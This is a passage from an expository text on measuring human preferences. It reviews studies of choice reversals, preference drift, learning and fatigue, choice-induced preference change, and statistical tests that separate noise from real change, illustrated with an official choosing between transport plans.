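Birnbaum's 2021 study collected enough answers to apply the model to each person separately. Twenty-four students took part online in April 2020. In each of the 30 blocks, they saw 12 pairs of gambles twice, plus two check questions in which one gamble was plainly better than the other. The questions came in a new random order each time. The gambles had three equally likely prizes. One pair, for example, offered a certain $8 or a gamble with two chances in three of $12 and one chance in three of $2. Birnbaum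 picked three students at random and paid each the prize from one of the gambles they had chosen.

He left out two students whose answers within blocks agreed only 51 and 54 percent of the time, about what random button-pressing would produce. Among the other 22, the median agreement was 90 percent, with a range of 60 to 99 percent. On average, people reversed 13.5 percent of their answers within blocks and 18.1 percent between blocks. Under the model, the within-block rate implies an error rate of about 7 percent. The difference between the two reversal rates implies that a person's true preference differed between two randomly chosen blocks on only about 6 percent of questions. If preferences did not change within blocks, most of the reversals in this two-hour study were therefore errors.

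Participants differed widely around the average. Birnbaum found evidence that 14 of the 22 changed their true preferences during the study. Four others held one set of preferences throughout, with error rates of 1 percent or less. For 21 of the 22, answers from blocks further apart disagreed more often, and this relationship was statistically significant for 15 of them. The median correlation between distance and disagreement was 0.79. This figure is inflated because Birnbaum first averaged the disagreements at each distance, which removes much of the random variation.

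Someone can have a low error rate and still choose badly. Two students gave the same answer to repeated questions 99 percent of the time but picked the plainly worse gamble in every check question. Birnbaum suggests they always chose the gamble with the narrower range of prizes. A person who misreads a question the same way every time makes no errors in the model's sense, so their mistake looks like a preference.

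The student labelled S20 gives the clearest example of a change. Up to block 21, S20's answers agreed within blocks about 77 percent of the time. From block 22 on, S20 gave nearly the same pattern of answers in every block, with one reversal in 108 pairs of replicates. When choosing between a certain $8 and the gamble on $12, S20 took the gamble in 9 of 42 answers before block 22 and in all 18 from then on. S20 did not answer like someone close to indifferent at any stage of the experiment, although the overall share of 45 percent would suggest that.

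S20's new choices formed a cycle: in each set of three gambles, S20 chose the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. Someone who always picks whichever gamble is more likely to pay more than the other would choose this way. No utility function can represent such a cycle, so a learner that fits a utility function would treat much of S20's late behaviour as noise. But S20's answers were almost perfectly repeatable when the same questions were asked again, which shows that the poor fit would come from the utility function rather than from random choice.

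The true-and-error model also fits S20 poorly. It assumes a constant error rate, but S20's reversal rate within blocks fell from 23 percent to about 1 percent. The data deviated significantly from the model for S20 and two others, more than chance would explain in a group of 22. S20's answers became steadier while the preferences moved, so the change has features of both learning and drift. The answers cannot show whether S20 had found a rule that seemed right or only one that made the remaining questions quicker to answer.

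### The dispute over independence

The 2021 results bear on a decade-old argument. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober tested whether people's preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Their statistical test and the formula 2p(1 − p) in the previous section both rely on the assumption that each answer to a question is an independent draw with a fixed probability. If that assumption holds, the choice shares contain all the useful information, but they can mislead if people move between different sets of preferences. For example, someone who always chose in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), but reversed its direction partway through, could produce shares that looked transitive.

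Regenwetter and colleagues asked 18 people 800 questions each in a single session. The questions included three sets of ten lottery pairs, and each pair came up 20 times, with at least 23 other questions between repeats. In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) re-examined one of the three sets. He treated the first answers to all ten questions as round 1, the second answers as round 2, and so on, then counted how many answers differed between each pair of rounds.

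If the answers are independent and their probabilities fixed, it should make no difference which round each answer comes from. Birnbaum therefore shuffled each person's 20 answers to each question among the rounds 100,000 times and compared the real data with the shuffled data. A person who changes preferences will have some pairs of rounds that match closely and others that differ a lot, so the number of differing answers will vary more from pair to pair than it does after shuffling. If the change is gradual, rounds that are further apart will also differ more.

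Eight of the 18 people departed significantly from independence on one or both measures, when chance alone would produce about one person on each. For 15 of the 18, answers differed more between rounds that were further apart. Subject 2 was the most striking case. In the first four rounds, Subject 2's answers across all ten pairs were split almost evenly between the two options. In the other 16 rounds, Subject 2 stuck to the same option in each pair in 145 of 160 answers. That looks more like settling into the task than like a preference that keeps changing.

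Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, defended the original analysis in *Reply*. They applied Smith and Batchelder's test, which counts how often a person's answer to a question differs from their previous answer to it. About 3 percent of 540 such tests found a violation, fewer than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. They also ran Birnbaum's tests on all three sets of lotteries, which were mixed together in the same session. In their view, a person whose preferences were changing should have shown it in all three sets, but no one had a significant violation in all three.

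Some of the disagreement is due to statistical power, the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. If someone picks one option 66 percent of the time, independence predicts about 8.5 changes from one answer to the next over 20 answers. Smith and Batchelder's test would reject independence only if there were four or fewer changes, or 13 or more. It also examines each question alone, so it can miss a small shift that affects ten questions at once. Birnbaum's measures combine the ten questions and are better at finding such shifts. With only 20 rounds, they will still miss many real changes, which could explain why the same person passed in one set and failed in another.

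Cha and colleagues also objected that Birnbaum's tests had unknown false alarm rates. They simulated people whose answers were independent and found that a test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gave them 4.2 to 6.4 percent of the time. That difference is far too small to raise the number of significant results from one or two to eight.

In his 2013 answer, Birnbaum reported that the correlation between distance and disagreement was positive in 42 of 54 cases across the three sets. He put the probability of that happening by chance at 3 in 100,000, but this overstates the evidence because the same 18 people supplied all three sets. The individual sets had 15, 12 and 15 positive correlations out of 18, and the average correlation was significantly above zero in each. When he combined all 30 questions, 13 of the 18 people showed at least one significant violation.

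He also pointed to experiments with Bahra in which 136 people answered 20 questions per block. Eighteen of them gave exactly opposite answers to all 20 questions in two different blocks. If answers were independent, the chance of that for any given pair of blocks would be less than one in a million.

Cha and colleagues' strongest argument concerned the true-and-error model's assumption that preferences can change between blocks but not within one. The experimenter decides where each block ends, and the participant does not know that changes are supposed to happen only at those points. If the model allowed changes at any time, it could fit any set of answers, for example by setting the error rate to zero and treating every reversal as a real change. The limit on when preferences may change is an identifying restriction, an assumption that lets the data single out one explanation where several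 would otherwise fit.

Birnbaum accepts that fixed preferences within a block are an approximation. He showed that some patterns of answers would still contradict the restricted model, and that Cha and colleagues had based part of their criticism on a special case in which the preference never changes. The model still needs the restriction, however. If answers grow less alike over time, that is good evidence against independence, but the exact split between error and change depends on where the experimenter draws the blocks. Asking the question again after a reversal can help narrow down whether it came from error or change.

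### A purpose-built test of neighbouring answers

The Regenwetter experiment was not set up to test independence. Wilcox (2024) designed an experiment for that purpose in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment* and did not find a violation. He looked for a different kind of dependence, in which the answer to one question affects the answer to the next.

In his experiment, 204 people each made 100 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, in two runs of 50 with a short survey in between. Twelve target questions appeared in both runs. In one run, the target came right after a question where most people would choose the riskier lottery, and in the other it came right after one where most would choose the safer. People should take more risk on the target after a risky choice if they tend to repeat their choices, and less if they tend to balance them.

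They did neither to any measurable degree. Wilcox's index of repetition averaged 0.0069, with a standard error of 0.0084. Even allowing for cases where people did not answer the preceding question as intended, the previous choice is therefore unlikely to have moved the next one by more than about 3 percentage points on average. He had chosen the sample size to give a 90 percent chance of detecting a link strong enough to double or halve the odds. The share of risky choices on the target questions also stayed almost the same from the first run to the second.

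Wilcox also needed an identifying restriction, so he assumed that answers about 50 questions apart do not influence each other. He had no way to test this. His result is also an average. He acknowledges that some people may repeat themselves while others alternate, and that the two habits would cancel out. Increases in some people's taste for risk could likewise offset decreases in other people's.

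The experiment could have detected gradual changes of the kind Birnbaum describes, but not easily. Someone who was temporarily more willing to take risks would tend to do so on two neighbouring questions, which would look like repetition. But Wilcox chose the preceding questions so that most people would answer them the same way, and an answer that nearly everyone gives is weak evidence of one person's mood. Each target question also appeared only twice, with a whole run between the two, so there were no repeats close enough together to estimate an error rate.

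His finding is therefore compatible with preferences that change slowly over two hours. It does suggest that when people choose between lotteries and see one question at a time, a learner does not need a general correction for them copying or offsetting their previous choice.

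## Testing whether reversals depend on time and order

The true-and-error model separates errors from real changes by assuming that preferences can change only between blocks. A simpler test, which doesn't require blocks, is whether people give the same answer to a repeated question less often as more questions or more time separate the two presentations.

If the official's preference is fixed and no answer influences another, the answers to two replicates of a question are equally likely to match whether the replicates are 2 questions apart or 200. If the official's weights drift, agreement falls as the gap grows, as in the MARTER example.

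### Two ways to run the gap test

One version is a logistic regression. Each repeated question supplies one observation, which counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × |difference in value| + c × gap

P is the probability of a match, and a sets the person's general level of consistency. The b term accounts for people being more consistent when one option is much better than the other. The coefficient c is zero if reversals come only from noise and negative if preferences drift. If a is 1.5, c is −0.01 and the options are equal in value, agreement is 82 percent at a gap of 1 question, 73 percent at 50 and 62 percent at 100. With data from several people, each person needs their own a and b, because some are noisier than others. The formula is only an approximation over long gaps, since agreement usually levels off once the first answer no longer helps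 to predict the second.

The permutation version does not assume a particular shape for the decline. It is the shuffling test that Birnbaum used on the Regenwetter data, applied to the correlation between distance and disagreement. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

Birnbaum illustrates this with two made-up people who answer ten questions in each of ten rounds. Both pick the first option 60 percent of the time on every question. One person's answers are scattered, and the correlation is −0.105. About 82 percent of shuffles produce a correlation at least that strong. The other person follows one ranking for six rounds and the exact opposite ranking for the last four, which gives a correlation of 0.943. Only about 3 shuffles in 10,000 produce one at least that strong.

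Cha and colleagues found fewer problems with this correlation than with the other measure. In their simulations of people with fixed preferences, its p-values differed detectably from the expected pattern for only one of five sets of choice probabilities.

Birnbaum's shuffle needs at least three presentations of each question, because swapping two answers doesn't change whether they match. The alternative is to shuffle the gaps between presentations among a person's repeated questions, which is valid if the gaps were assigned at random.

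Either version needs a lot of data. Suppose one person answers 60 replicates, half of them close together and half far apart, and true agreement falls from 80 percent for the close ones to 70 percent for the distant ones. The standard error of that 10-point difference is 11 points, so the test would usually miss it. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would take almost 600 replicates. Researchers can reach that number by pooling answers from many people, but the result then describes the group. A shift in the same direction for everyone is easier to detect because it changes the overall share of answers. Wilcox cites three earlier lottery experiments in which people became more cautious as they went on.

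### What order the questions need

The test needs both short and long gaps between repeats of a question, and nothing else that affects consistency should vary with the gap. A random question order meets both requirements, but software that chooses questions during the session may not. If it quickly repeats any question that got a surprising answer, the short gaps will contain too many slips, and drift will be harder to detect.

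Memory causes the opposite problem, because people who copy a recent answer, as Camerer's students may have done on immediate repeats, will agree with themselves more at short gaps even if their preferences never change. Filler questions make repeats harder to recognise. The Regenwetter experiment included 200 of them, according to Cha and colleagues, and also kept repeats well apart. Spacing limits copying but removes the shortest gaps, which are the most useful for estimating the error rate. A researcher who keeps the short gaps can leave them out of one analysis and check whether agreement still falls as the gaps lengthen.

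A question's position in the session also matters, because the longest gaps are always between an early question and a late one. If people answer erratically until they warm up, agreement will be lower at long gaps for that reason alone. Wilcox put seven buffer questions at the start and end of each run, so that people could practise first and the questions he cared about would not fall where concentration might lapse. The regression can also control for the position of the first replicate.

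### Snack choices over 210 questions

*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) applied the regression to an experiment with 30 people. Each person first saw 60 snacks and stated how much they would pay for each, from $0 to $3. They then saw the snacks again and could revise their prices. Then, in a brain scanner, they made 210 choices between two snacks, with up to three seconds for each. They knew that one choice would be selected at random and that they would receive the snack they had chosen to eat at the end.

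The 210 questions covered 150 different pairs, 60 of which appeared twice. Each snack appeared seven times. The order was random, and scanning during the choices took about 21 minutes.

People chose the snack with the higher stated price only 64 percent of the time. For 26 of the 30 people, the researchers could predict a choice better from the person's other choices than from the stated prices. The values may have changed, or the stated prices may have been inaccurate from the start.

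The repeated pairs provide more direct evidence of change. Across 1,726 of them, people were more likely to pick the same snack again when the two presentations were closer together (the coefficient on the gap was negative, p < 0.0001). People may have remembered and repeated some earlier choices, but in a random order of 210 questions, two presentations are about 70 questions apart on average, and only about 5 percent of repeats fall within five questions of each other. The regression used one gap coefficient for everybody, so it can't show how many of the 30 people changed.

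### Updating values after every choice

Zylberberg and colleagues devised an algorithm called Reval to describe how the values changed. It starts each snack at its stated price. After each choice, it raises the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount, δ (delta), and lowers the value of the rejected snack by the same amount. Suppose someone states prices of $1.50 for crisps and $1.60 for nuts but then picks the crisps. If δ is $0.18, the crisps rise to $1.68 and the nuts fall to $1.42, so Reval now predicts that the person will pick the crisps if offered the same pair again.

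For each person and each candidate δ, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted every choice from the two snacks' values at that moment. They kept the δ with the lowest deviance, a measure of how poorly the predictions fit. The best-fitting δ was positive for everyone and averaged $0.18 (standard error $0.016). At that average, each choice shifts the difference between the two snacks' values by $0.36, which is large on a $3 scale. Once a regression included the updated values, the stated prices made no detectable difference.

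In a version with separate steps for the two snacks, the chosen snack typically gained more value than the rejected one lost. The updated values also better explained response times and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region associated with valuation.

An extra parameter can improve a fit without describing anything real. The researchers therefore simulated each person's choices as if the stated prices were the true values and never changed. The best-fitting δ for the simulated choices clustered around zero.

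This control works only if the stated prices were accurate. Suppose someone states a price of $1.50 for crisps but would pay $2.00 throughout the experiment. The crisps will win more often than their stated price predicts. Reval will raise their value after each win, which will improve its predictions. The best δ will then be positive even though the person's preference hasn't changed. The problem is easier to see in the paper's cross-check, which replaced the updated values with a count of how often each snack had already won and lost, and gave almost the same δ.

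### What a choice reveals about a fixed value

Psychologists had run into this problem in research on choice-induced preference change, the idea that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, which Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's rating goes down, which researchers call the spreading of alternatives. For half a century, they took this spreading as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

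Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spreading will appear even if preferences never change. Their proof assumes that ratings reflect preferences accurately on average but with some noise, and that people tend to choose what they prefer. If people rate two art prints equally the first time and their preferences are fixed, the prints' average second ratings should also be equal. But the people who choose print A probably liked it more all along, so they will tend to rate it higher the second time, and those who choose print B will tend to rate B higher. In both groups, the chosen print's rating therefore rises relative to the rejected one's, because the choice reveals a difference that the first ratings missed.

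The error can account for a whole result. In an experiment that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one with the same rating. They picked the rejected sticker 37 percent of the time. The experimenters compared that figure with 50 percent and concluded that rejecting a sticker made children like it less. But three of the six possible rankings of the stickers put the chosen one above the rejected one, and in two of those three, the third sticker also ranks above the rejected one. Children with fixed preferences should therefore pick the rejected sticker about a third of the time.

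Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the standard experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences. Chosen items rose relative to rejected ones after hard choices, but hardly at all after easy ones. The theory that people justify their choices predicts the same pattern, so finding it in real data does not favour that theory over an artefact that appears without any preference change.

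### Designs that avoid the artefact

Chen and Risen used a control group that chose last. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some chose between the two rankings, and others chose after both. The second group also showed spreading, although they ranked the prints again before choosing. Only additional spreading in the first group would therefore be evidence that choosing changes preferences. According to Izuma and Murayama, this study found no such evidence. A second study, which made the choice more important, found a marginal effect (p = 0.06).

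Another approach is to prevent the choice from reflecting any preference. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters. People's ratings rose for the destinations they thought they had chosen, but did not change when a computer made the choice.

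*Does choice change preferences?* describes a design that needs no deception. The experimenter randomly makes one of two lotteries plainly better, so people have a financial reason to pick it. Their choice therefore reveals nothing about their tastes, and later choices can show whether picking an option affects how much they like it.

Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of studies that did not. In the latest meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies free of the artefact, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence of publication bias. If ratings follow a normal curve, this means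 that someone who has just chosen will show more spreading than someone in a control group about 61 percent of the time.

Choosing therefore seems to change preferences somewhat. The official might come to like plan A a little more after picking it at question 4, which would make a later reversal less likely. But a learner should raise its estimate of A's utility after that answer even if choosing has no such effect, because the answer is evidence about what the official already preferred.

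### Replaying the choices backwards

The snack experiment had no control group that chose last, so Zylberberg and colleagues used the order of the choices instead. If a person's values are fixed, the order of the choices carries no information about them, however inaccurate the stated prices were. Reval should then fit equally well whether it runs through the choices forward or backward. It fitted better in the true order (p < 0.0001), and mistakes in the stated prices alone cannot explain that difference.

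Running Reval backwards still gave a better fit than the stated prices alone. Some of Reval's success may therefore come from correcting inaccurate prices, which Zylberberg and colleagues do not rule out. They also checked whether the stated prices became worse at predicting choices as the session went on, as would happen if values gradually moved away from those prices. They told the reviewers that the trend was in that direction but was not significant (p = 0.32).

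The researchers then applied Reval to data from two other snack experiments. In one, people chose between every possible pair of 16 snacks twice, making 240 choices in total. Reval again fitted the choices better in their true order than in reverse. The other experiment, by Sepulveda and colleagues, had 31 people and 60 snacks. The best δ was again larger than in simulations with fixed values, but Reval fitted the choices no better in their true order than in reverse.

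That experiment alternated between blocks of 40 questions in which people picked the snack they liked more and blocks in which they picked the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that switching tasks may have affected people's values in ways that Reval does not capture, but they say they do not know the reason for the failure. The failure matters because the reverse-order test is their main evidence that a positive δ is not an artefact of inaccurate stated prices.

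In the reviews *eLife* published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that choosing might make people's sense of a snack's value more precise as well as change the value itself, and that a better fit in the true order does not rule this out. The reviewer also suggested that past wins might give a snack a head start in the next comparison without making it more desirable. Zylberberg and colleagues accept that such a model might explain their results but did not test it. In perceptual tasks, *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* found that previous choices mainly affected how people built up evidence for the next answer, with no comparable role for a head start, but the same may not be true of snacks.

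Food may also be a special case, because hunger and cravings change quickly. The participants ate nothing between choices. If they had just eaten a bag of crisps, they might have wanted crisps less, which is the opposite of what Reval predicts. Appetite doesn't affect the official's choice of bus plan, so the official's preferences may be steadier than preferences for snacks, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

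### Why a time effect does not reveal its cause

Zylberberg and colleagues show that the same results could arise if choosing a snack has no effect on its value, although Reval's description suggests that choosing makes it more valuable. In their correlated-evidence model, a person comparing two snacks forms a rapid series of noisy impressions of each one's value and adds up the differences until the total is large enough to settle the choice. Each impression tends to resemble the one before, whereas standard models make impressions independent of each other apart from the snack's underlying value. When a snack appears again, its impressions continue from where they left off.

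If the crisps happen to seem especially attractive at question 50, the person will probably choose them, and they will probably still seem attractive when they next appear. The choice can predict the later preference without causing it, because both have a common cause. The researchers interpret this cause as a state of mind, such as hunger or a desire for something salty, that lasts longer than one choice.

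The researchers fitted the model to each person's data, simulated new choices from it and ran Reval on them. The best δ was positive for every simulated person and similar in size to the real ones. The true order also fitted better than the reverse. Order matters even though the values wander without a preferred direction, because each value starts at the stated price and gradually moves away from it. Early choices are therefore closer to Reval's starting values than late ones are.

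| What happened to the values | Best δ | Does the true order fit better? |
|---|---|---|
| They were fixed and the stated prices were accurate | Near zero | No |
| They were fixed but the stated prices were inaccurate | Positive | No |
| Each choice changed them | Positive | Yes |
| They wandered away from the stated prices | Positive | Yes |

The reverse-order test can detect movement, but it gives the same results for the last two rows. The gap test does not separate them reliably either. Lee and Holyoak (2024) found that the values of two options move apart while people are still deliberating and then partly move back. A temporary shift like this would make nearby replicates agree more often than distant ones, as drift does.

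The cause affects how the software should order its questions. If picking plan A makes the official like it more, offering A early against weak rivals would improve its chances later. If the official's preference is drifting at random, the order of the questions should not affect the final preference.

The correlated-evidence model is intended only to show what is possible. In the model, a snack's value changes only while the person is considering that snack, whereas hunger grows with time whether or not the snack is on the screen.

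### Correcting for slow drift

Slow drift can also make independent answers look as if they influence one another. We can adapt an example that Birnbaum gives with marbles. Suppose the official answers two questions in each of 100 rounds, each a choice between a cheap plan and a fast plan. The official has a 20 percent chance of picking the fast plan on each question in the first 50 rounds, and an 80 percent chance in the last 50. The two answers in a round never influence each other, but they will match in about 68 rounds. Someone who knew only that the official picked the fast plan half the time would expect 50 matches, and might conclude that the first answer was affecting the second.

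Perception researchers have tried to remove this effect. Their subjects decide, for example, whether a sound came mainly from the left or the right. A subject answers "right" when the evidence for it passes a threshold called the decision criterion. If the criterion drifts slowly, the subject will give runs of similar answers and may seem to be repeating choices that earned a reward.

In *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* (2020), Lak and colleagues proposed a correction for slow drift. An answer can influence the next one but not the previous one, whereas drift links it to both. They therefore subtracted the link between each answer and the previous one from the link between that answer and the next.

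In *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, Gupta and Brody (2022) tested the correction on simulated subjects whose habits they knew. It worked when answers had no effect on later ones, and when subjects tended equally to repeat successful answers and to switch after unsuccessful ones. It failed for most other habits, even without any drift. When simulated subjects tended to repeat every answer, successful or not, the correction falsely made them appear to switch after unsuccessful ones.

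The correction failed because a tendency to repeat answers links each answer to the one before it as well as the one after it. Subtracting one link from the other therefore removes a real habit along with any drift. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* also concludes that the correction is unsuitable. The mistake can affect published conclusions. Gupta and Brody note that the International Brain Laboratory first found that its subjects tended to repeat answers after both successes and failures. After the correction, they appeared to switch after failures, the same false pattern that appeared in the simulations.

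The correction would be even less useful in preference elicitation, where answers are neither successes nor failures. Over a long session with no overall trend, an answer is, on average, linked as strongly to the next answer as to the previous one. Subtracting one link from the other would therefore give roughly zero whether the official was copying earlier answers or drifting slowly.

Gupta and Brody recommend fitting a model that includes both slow drift and the effect of the previous answer. In their model, the decision criterion is the sum of a fixed baseline, a slow random walk, and a shift that depends on the previous answer and whether it was successful. The model can separate drift from the effect of the previous answer because the random walk builds up over many questions, while the shift can change from one question to the next. In simulations, fitting the model recovered both the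 path of the drift and the effect of the previous answer. When the random steps in the drift were larger than the perceptual noise, the estimated effect of the previous answer still had the right direction, but estimates of its strength were biased and unstable.

They also applied both methods to 19 rats, which had completed an average of about 50,000 trials each. The subtraction made all the rats look alike, while the model preserved the differences between them. The model's estimates were still reasonably accurate with 1,000 simulated trials, the smallest number they tried, but that is nearly five times as many choices as each person made in the snack experiment.

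## Separating learning from drift and fatigue

When replicates agree less the further apart they are, something has changed between the official's early and late answers. The official may have settled on what they want (learning), kept changing their mind (drift), or grown tired (fatigue). Learning and drift are both reasons to give the late answers more weight, but fatigue makes them less reliable than the early ones.

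### Three changes that people call learning

One kind of learning is practice with the task. By question 10 the official knows where the screen shows cost and travel time, and misreads the numbers less often. The official's weights on cost and time stay the same, so practice raises only the noise scale θ.

New information about the options can change a person's answers without changing their preferences. Suppose the official learns at question 12 that the quoted trip times leave out waiting at the stop. Answers about the affected plans may change immediately, although the official cares about time and money exactly as before.

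People may also discover their own preferences. The official may never have had to say how many minutes of passengers' time a million euros should buy, and so has to work it out while answering. The weights then move until the official is content with the trade-off. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) uses the term "value learning" for this and "institutional learning" for practice with the task.

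### Discovered or constructed preferences

Value learning assumes that people already have preferences to discover. The economist Charles Plott defended that assumption in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need reflection and practice to find out what they are. If so, choices that violate standard theory are early errors that should disappear with experience.

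Many market experiments fit this account, with anomalies often becoming rarer as people trade repeatedly. Feedback seems to help. In a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker, repetition reduced the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of expected utility theory, only when people saw the results of their choices. If Plott is right, elicitation software should let the official practise and then rely mainly on the later answers.

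In a 2003 paper on what they called coherent arbitrariness, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec made the best-known case for the opposite view, that people construct preferences while answering. They asked MBA students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with above-median digits offered 57 to 107 percent more than the rest. Yet almost all the students valued a keyboard above a trackball, and a better wine above an ordinary one.

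In another of their experiments, people said whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise again for 10 cents (one group) or 50 cents (the other). They then named their own price for noises of different lengths. Both groups asked for more money to hear longer noises, but the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. The difference lasted through all nine questions. Each person's answers were consistent with one another, although an arbitrary number had set their overall level. On this view, answers that become steadier during a session do not show that the person had a preference before it began.

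The two views predict different results for people who start in different places. Suppose the software shows one official cheap plans first and another, with the same priorities, fast plans first. Their trade-offs should converge if they are discovering their preferences, but if they are constructing them, each may settle on a different trade-off and stick to it. Korhonen and Wallenius observed that users' starting points could affect where they ended up, which favours construction. But their users also tended to stop after a few rounds, perhaps before they could converge.

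Neither side has settled the matter. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect of the starting price. But Braga, Humphrey and Starmer reported in 2009 that market experience eliminated some anomalies and created new ones, which counts against the idea that experience only removes errors. Valuations could also stabilize in a market because people copy the prices they have just seen.

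Daniel Kahneman took both positions at different times. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky, in their first paper on prospect theory, treated departures from expected utility as errors that people would normally correct if they could. Kahneman later rejected a similar argument when Plott made it.

### What each cause should look like

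Learning, fatigue and drift should each leave a different pattern in a long session with many replicates.

| Cause | Reversals between close repeats | Choices over the session |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with the task | Fall, then level off | Favour the same options more reliably |
| New information | May rise briefly when the information arrives | Shift once, on the questions it affects |
| Discovery of a preference | Fall, then level off | Move towards a settled trade-off |
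| Fatigue | Rise late in the session | Favour the same options less reliably |
| Drift | Show no general trend | Keep moving, and may move back |

Drift can look like practice or fatigue because it changes how close the options are, and close options produce more reversals. If the official's weight on cost drifts from 0.5 up to 0.6, plan A's lead over B grows and the reversal rate falls from 39 to 11 percent (at a noise scale of 1), as it might after practice. If the weight drifts down to 4/9, the plans tie and the rate rises to 50 percent, as it might with fatigue. Looking at many different questions helps, because drift makes some comparisons closer and others less close, while practice should lower the reversal rate on all of them and fatigue should raise it.

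Fatigue can also make answers steadier. A tired official who starts picking the cheaper plan every time will stop reversing their choices, and their answers will look like those of someone who has discovered that only cost matters. Birnbaum's student S20 posed the same problem.

Some reversals may persist however much people practice, because a person who is indifferent between two options can keep switching between them without making a mistake. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this explanation against learning by showing people the same menus repeatedly without feedback. More participants chose in line with utility theory on the last pass through the menus than on the first, so indifference could not explain all the reversals.

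### Less noise or different weights

Even a clear change in the answers may have two explanations, because fitting the logistic choice rule can estimate only the products of the noise scale θ and the weights. For the official's answers, these products are a cost coefficient, θ × wC, and a time coefficient, θ × wT.

Suppose the coefficients for cost and time are 1.0 and 0.5 in the first half of the session and 2.0 and 1.0 in the second. Both have doubled, so the official makes the same trade-off with less noise. A million euros is worth two minutes of average trip time in both halves.

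Now suppose the coefficients move from 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.0 and 1.0, so that a million euros is worth one minute. If θ stayed fixed, the official has come to care twice as much about time. But the same coefficients would result if the official cared half as much about money and θ had doubled. The convention that the weights add up to 1 gives a third description, in which θ rises from 1.5 to 2 and both weights become 0.5. The answers fit all three descriptions equally well, so we can tell from them that the ratio of the weights changed, but not which weight moved or how much of the change was due to noise.

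A single repeated question reveals even less. Suppose the software compares plan A (40 million euros, 40 minutes) with two new plans, E (42 million euros, 37 minutes) and F (43 million euros, 33 minutes).

| Cost and time coefficients | What changed | Chance of picking A over E | Chance of picking A over F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.5 | Starting point | 62% | 38% |
| 2.0 and 1.0 | Less noise | 73% | 27% |
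| 1.0 and 0.33 | Time matters less | 73% | 66% |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | Time matters more | 27% | 2% |

Less noise and a lower weight on time can't be distinguished from the A-or-E answers alone, because both raise A's share to 73 percent. The reversal rate doesn't help either, because it is 39 percent in both cases and also in the last row, where the official has come to favour E. The two explanations can be separated by adding the A-or-F question, because less noise raises A's share against E but lowers it against F, while a lower weight on time raises both.

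Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this idea into a standard test in 1993. To apply it here, an analyst fits the rule to each half of the session separately, then to both halves together, with the same weights but a noise scale that may differ between halves. If only the noise scale changed, the joint model should fit almost as well as the separate ones. With two coefficients, the analyst compares twice the loss in log-likelihood (a measure of fit) with a threshold of 3.84. If the weights stayed the same, the result would exceed that threshold about 5 percent of the time in large samples.

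The analyst can test whether the noise scale changed only if the joint model passes. If it fails, the weights changed relative to each other, so there is no common set of weights against which to measure the noise. The test also assumes that the weighted sum and the logistic rule are right. If the official switches to a simple rule such as "never pay more than 45 million", the coefficients will change in ways that neither a new noise scale nor new relative weights would describe.

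### Learning and fatigue in choice surveys

Economists and transport researchers often use surveys in which each person makes a series of choices between described options. Asking each person more questions produces more data, but it also allows more time for learning and fatigue to affect the answers. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, point out that either can change both the weights and the noise scale, and describe the earlier evidence for such effects as mixed.

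Concern about fatigue may be exaggerated. A comparison of several surveys found no clear fall in the noise scale during any of them. The weights on particular attributes did vary from question to question, and people relied less on the fixed advantage or disadvantage that some options have regardless of their attributes. Allowing the noise scale to vary made little or no difference to the main conclusions.

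However, a flat average can hide changes in individuals. In a field survey whose model allowed for different patterns of response, most people's weights and noise stayed the same, but nearly all the others showed both learning and fatigue. If someone's answers become more consistent and then less consistent, comparing the start of the survey with the end may show no change.

The results may also depend on whether the model lets people differ in their weights and noise, which Czajkowski and colleagues examine. Suppose half the respondents prefer the cheaper plan, half prefer the faster one, and everyone picks their preferred plan 90 percent of the time. The cheaper plan gets 50 percent of the choices, so in a model with one set of weights for everybody, the respondents would appear to be guessing. If half of those who preferred the faster plan then change their minds, the cheaper plan's share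 rises to 70 percent. In the model, this could appear as a fall in noise, although everybody's error rate stayed at 10 percent and a quarter of the respondents changed their preference.

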